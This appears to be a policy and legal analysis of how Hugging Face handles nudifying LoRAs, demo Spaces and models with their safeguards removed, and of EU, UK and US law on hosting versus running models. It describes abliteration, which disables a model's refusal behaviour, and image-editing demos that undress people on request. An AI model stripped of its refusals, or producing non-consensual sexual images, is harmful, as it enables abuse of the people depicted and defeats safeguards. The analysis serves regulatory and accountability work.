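Hugging Face's ban on sexual content "created without explicit consent" fits a picture well, but it is harder to apply to a LoRA, which isn't a picture and which perhaps nobody has yet used to make one. A demo partly removes this difficulty, because once the Space has produced a picture, there is content to judge, and the hub's own computers made it.

Gorwa and Veale describe three ways a moderator can judge a tool. The easiest is to infer what its developer intended from its name and description. The moderator can also wait for evidence that people have misused it, or assess what it can do and how likely misuse is. The last two take more work because the hub has to follow what happens outside its site or predict what might happen.

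Whether a rule tests for intent matters a great deal for demos. A LoRA with a celebrity's name and a sexual file name fails such a test at once, but a general image editor passes even if it will undress anyone on request. Seven of the nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested complied with such requests, and GitHub's rule would probably allow all seven.

A hub could judge files by their purpose, since a stricter standard would remove many useful models, and judge demos by how they respond to abusive requests. Assessing capability in general takes a lot of work, but testing a demo for one kind of abuse takes little. Hugging Face's single policy allows separate tests for files and demos but doesn't require them.

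### Complaints

Under Hugging Face's procedure for copyright disputes, the copyright owner sends a takedown notice, the uploader can contest it, and the owner then has 14 US business days to take legal action. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders who disagree with a moderation decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

A woman who finds a model built to make nude pictures of her can report it through a simpler but vaguer process. She can use the site's reporting link, which Australia's eSafety Commissioner also lists in its *Hugging Face* guide, or write to the company's safety address. Hassan asked Hugging Face what happens when someone reports that a tool was used against them.

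Complaints work much better against files than against demos. A LoRA may have the victim's name on it, so she or a journalist can find it and report it. If a stranger uploads her photograph to a general image editor, the Space returns the edited picture only to that stranger. She may never learn that it exists, and if she does, the picture probably won't reveal which Space made it. A hub that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about named models.

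### Enforcement against sexual models

In July 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities. One, which produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been up for almost five months. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked for specific reports. It didn't answer when asked whether it looked for such models itself. After Transformer sent the links, the company removed some models but left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress made at 15.

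Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen LoRAs from one user. They targeted people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior judge. Their file names linked them to an image model used mainly for pornography, and none had an age gate. Most of the uploaders from the 2025 investigation still had accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files, including the model of the teenage-looking actress.

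These cases suggest that Hugging Face mostly acts on individual links that people send it. They don't show how often it enforces the rule, because journalists look for models that are still up and can't count those already deleted. But someone who uploads a dozen files with explicit names is easy to find, so a careful moderator wouldn't have missed these cases.

Neither investigation reports whether visitors could run the models on the site with one click. The clearest evidence of one-click abuse is still the free undressing Spaces that AI Forensics found, which broke the same rule.

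### Models with their safeguards removed

Intent is harder to judge with language models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. One common method, abliteration, disables a small part of the model that determines whether it refuses a request.

Hugging Face bans content designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests could help with all of these, but its maker may have built it for another purpose. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply "turns a model into an answering machine". The 6,500 models therefore cannot all be counted as violations, and they were only about 0.2% of the models on the site.

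Some uploaders openly advertise models for cyberattacks. In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same creator with their safeguards removed stayed on the hub, including one that required users to accept conditions first. Other developers still offered models they described as built for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it removed the first model and left the others up.

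If the company judges models by their stated purpose, it treats those other models inconsistently. Judging them this way also encourages uploaders to choose blander names, since a model marketed as "unrestricted" can do the same things as one marketed for cyberattacks. Testing what the models do would avoid this, but it would also flag models that people want for fiction or legitimate security work.

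Stokel-Walker doesn't report whether any of these models could be run on the site either. The answer matters more here than for a celebrity LoRA, because some of the models derive from leading open-weight language models that are probably too large for a home computer. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguished that from offering the results to everyone. Hosted inference would also let people without the hardware use the models. For the largest models, a provider's decision not to serve an altered version could therefore prevent more casual misuse than a warning on the download page would.

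### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, but the deal hasn't closed. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). On 4 December the companies still expected to close it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

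Nvidia has announced no change to Hugging Face's content rules, and ConductAtlas had recorded none by 21 October, seven weeks after the acquisition was announced. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that developers would still choose their own inference providers (Huang, 2026), so the split in responsibility for widgets looks likely to continue. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but gave no details.

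## Does the law treat running a model differently from hosting its files?

A website that stores a user's file is usually not liable for it until the site learns of a problem. A website whose computers generate a picture has less protection, because no user uploaded it. The law might treat the site as the picture's maker, or as a supplier of the tool that made it. New laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom partly settle the question, but much of it is still open.

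A hobbyist might publish a Space on Hugging Face that runs an image editor, using weights that another developer released and a GPU that Hugging Face provides for free. A visitor uploads a photograph of a colleague, and the Space returns a nude picture of her. The visitor asked for the picture, the hobbyist wrote the page, the developer trained the model, and Hugging Face ran it.

### The EU ban

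Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of people without their explicit consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict that person in sexually explicit activity. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

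Supplying a system breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and makes such material, without significant technical modification, as "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Using a system breaks the ban only if the user's purpose is to make the banned material.

A Space that advertises undressing people clearly falls under the first case. The second matters more to hubs because it can apply to a general image editor that nobody built for abuse. AI Forensics tested nine leading editing models and seven complied, so the outcome is easy to foresee. An authority would probably have to repeat the test to show that the outcome is also reproducible.

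The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it would be hard to show an authority that a Space has adequate safeguards if it has no filter and its model doesn't refuse.

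The preamble also distinguishes suppliers who control a running system from those who release one openly. A supplier who keeps control, for instance through a web interface, may need ways to track and report misuse. When people bypass a safeguard, the supplier has to take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open-source. Someone who runs a demo can correct it for every visitor at once, which nobody can do for downloaded copies.

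The ban doesn't cover sexualised pictures that leave intimate parts covered and show no explicit activity, so it would miss many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. It would also miss some of the requests to the decoy Spaces, which included attempts to sexualise women without undressing them.

### Whether a file of weights is an AI system

The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one. According to the AI Act's original preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On this reading, the Space is a system but the weights it loads are not. If a hub switched off its demos and kept the files, much of its catalogue would then fall outside the ban.

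That reading is plausible but not settled. The new preamble mentions open-source releases, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some published software. A repository that includes a ready-made program for running the weights looks more like a system than the weights alone do. An open-source licence is no defence, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

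The law is especially unclear about a LoRA made for sexual pictures of one woman. It does nothing until somebody loads it alongside a base model, but making those pictures may be its only purpose. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they doubt that the ban does so adequately. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version may clarify the point, though only courts can give a binding interpretation.

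### Who is responsible for the Space's picture?

The AI Act puts most duties on a system's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, even for free. Hugging Face's term "inference provider" means something different, though one company can be both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act applies to providers outside the EU if they supply the EU market, so it can cover American companies. The table applies the ban to the example. Its middle column is a reading of the Act, not a set of rulings.

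| Party | Likely position under the ban | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist | Provider of the system, having combined a model with an interface | "Placing on the market" requires a commercial activity, and a free hobby project may not be one |
| The model's developer | Provider of the model, but probably not of this Space | The developer may offer a similar system of its own |
| Hugging Face | Host of somebody else's system | Running the system on free GPUs may make the company one of its suppliers |
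| The visitor | User with a banned purpose | The Act's duties on users exclude purely personal activity, which may leave only criminal law |

Hugging Face's best defence is that it neither built the Space nor put its name on it. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and a host could argue that it does none of these. A critic could reply that Hugging Face does far more than pass on a file, because it pays for the GPU and runs the program each time the visitor presses the button. The Act's definitions don't clearly cover a company that runs a stranger's system for free.

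Responsibility is easier to assign for a widget. The inference provider chooses which models to serve and charges for them, so its activity is plainly commercial. When Hugging Face's own inference service runs the model, the company can't say that another business ran it.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the AI Office has sole charge of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. The Office also has sole charge of systems built into the largest online platforms. In the example, the model and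 the Space come from different people, so a national authority would probably handle the case.

If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the 7% limit could apply to Nvidia's turnover. That would give Nvidia a much stronger financial reason to deal with undressing Spaces, provided the ban applies to hosts.

### The Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a company that stores what users upload is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts promptly to remove the content or disable access once it finds out. It also has no general duty to monitor what it stores. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, so they protect a hub that stores weights or the code of a Space.

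The law's protection for hosts may not shield the hub from liability for the picture. It covers information that a user provides, and the law's preamble excludes information that comes from the host. Hugging Face could argue that the hobbyist's code and the visitor's request determined everything in the picture. The woman in the picture could reply that it didn't exist until Hugging Face's machine generated it. Her argument would be stronger if the company had chosen to promote the Space, because the protection is meant for hosts that play a neutral, technical role.

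Even if the protection does apply, Hugging Face has to act promptly once someone reports a LoRA or a Space, or risk liability. People can rarely report the generated picture itself, because only the visitor receives it.

Shultz and colleagues also criticise the EU's rules more broadly because they apply only after the harm has occurred and rely on victims to find the images. The rules set no fixed deadline for removing images, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours. The strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, but most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore.

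Shultz and colleagues audited 200 websites and found one in six women in the European Parliament depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. They also found 22 of the parliament's members on "gateway" pages, which link to a nudifying app beside a politician's biography or portrait. A gateway page doesn't run a model, so a ban on AI systems may not apply to it. The same is true of the posts on Hugging Face that rate undressing services.

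### The United Kingdom's offence

The UK's law covers files more clearly than the EU's. Under Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. That covers both a file of weights and a Space, so a court wouldn't need to decide whether a model is a system. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

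The prosecution must show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the defendant supplied the thing for that use. A LoRA with a woman's name and a sexual title would probably meet this test. A general image editor is a harder case, even if it undresses people on request, because most of its uses are innocent. A supplier who knew that most requests were sexual and did nothing would be at greater legal risk.

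Suppliers have a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people making such images without consent. This gives the creator of an image-editing Space a strong reason to add a filter.

The Act also protects internet companies that store a user's generator, provided they didn't know what it was when the user uploaded it and promptly remove it or disable access once they find out. This exception covers "storing information" and doesn't mention running a generator. A prosecutor could argue that Hugging Face supplies a service when it runs the Space, and so loses the exception. Hugging Face could reply that the hobbyist supplies the service and that the company offers its GPUs for general use. The Act's wording doesn't settle which argument is right.

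The exception also means that switching off a demo wouldn't be enough if the file is itself a generator of fake intimate images, as a LoRA of a particular woman might be. Once the hub knows what the file is, it has to remove the file or block access to it to keep its protection.

British nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad, but Hugging Face is an American company. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the company supplied the tool within England and Wales, which is open to dispute when the computer is in one country and the visitor in another. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police guidance on the new offence.

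A separate offence covers tools for making child sexual abuse images. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit suitable organisations to possess such tools for testing. That could help hubs or their auditors legally check whether a model can make these images. The EU ban also allows for testing where national law provides a defence.

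### The United States

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. It doesn't ban the tools that make such images. Since May 2026, it has required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

In the example, the Space returns the picture only to the visitor. If the visitor keeps it private, the Act probably doesn't apply to anyone involved. A visitor who posts it on a social network may have committed a crime, and the network has to remove the picture on request, but the Space can stay online. The removal rule doesn't cover weights either, since a model file is not an image. It could cover the sample pictures that model creators can display on their Hugging Face pages, a feature Senator Hassan mentions in her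 letter for the Joint Economic Committee.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits, though not from federal criminal charges, over information that someone else provided. Weights that a user uploads fit that description well. The protection doesn't extend to information that the website helped to create or develop, and whether a model's output falls into that category is an open question.

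A hub could argue that its GPU is a neutral tool and that the visitor supplied the photograph and the instruction. But the visitor didn't draw the nude body, and no other user uploaded it. Hugging Face has a better claim to protection in the example than a company that runs its own chatbot, because other people wrote the Space and trained the model. Its claim is weaker when its own inference service produces the picture.

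Some researchers think companies in this position should act even without a clear legal duty. *Audio Deepfakes and the Regulation of the Landlords of Creativity* (Chau and He, 2025), which Hassan's letter cites, argues that whoever controls the infrastructure for generative AI is well placed to limit misuse and should take reasonable steps after learning of harmful activity. This is a proposal about what the law should require, and a hub could meet it by acting on reports without screening every request.

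State law can reach the tools more directly. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several nudifying websites under California's law against unfair business practices. California then passed AB 621 in 2025, which lets victims sue businesses that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate. A hub that kept giving free GPU time to a nudifying Space after receiving evidence about it might be liable under this law. The case against a hub that only stored a general image editor would be much weaker.

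### Official reactions to the July findings

AI Forensics' study of Hugging Face drew official responses in both the United States and France within two days. Hassan wrote to the company on 30 July 2026 and requested answers by 20 August. She asked for a timetable for its work on the "gap" in safeguards that the company had reportedly acknowledged. She also asked who is responsible for preventing misuse, and her question covers much the same parties as the example above. A detailed answer to that question would help a court or regulator decide how much control Hugging Face has over a Space. In the letter, Hassan did not accuse the company of breaking a particular law.

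In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The EU ban was still four months away, so these bodies could then use only the Digital Services Act and existing criminal law. Authorities can now apply the ban to any undressing Spaces that remain available.

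The Commission's first step, on the day the ban took effect, was to request information under the Digital Services Act from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudifying apps on their services. Its announcement doesn't mention any model hub. App stores are a sensible place to start because, in the Commission's view, they are often the main route to these apps.

Nudifying websites were also still easy to reach. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that on the same day, nine of the biggest were online and most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that such a tool can require only an email address to sign up and offer the first few pictures for free. The first day is too early to judge the ban, but its effect on hub demos will depend partly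 on these sites. If authorities enforce the ban only against hubs, people who want to make fake nudes of a colleague can easily switch to a nudifying site.
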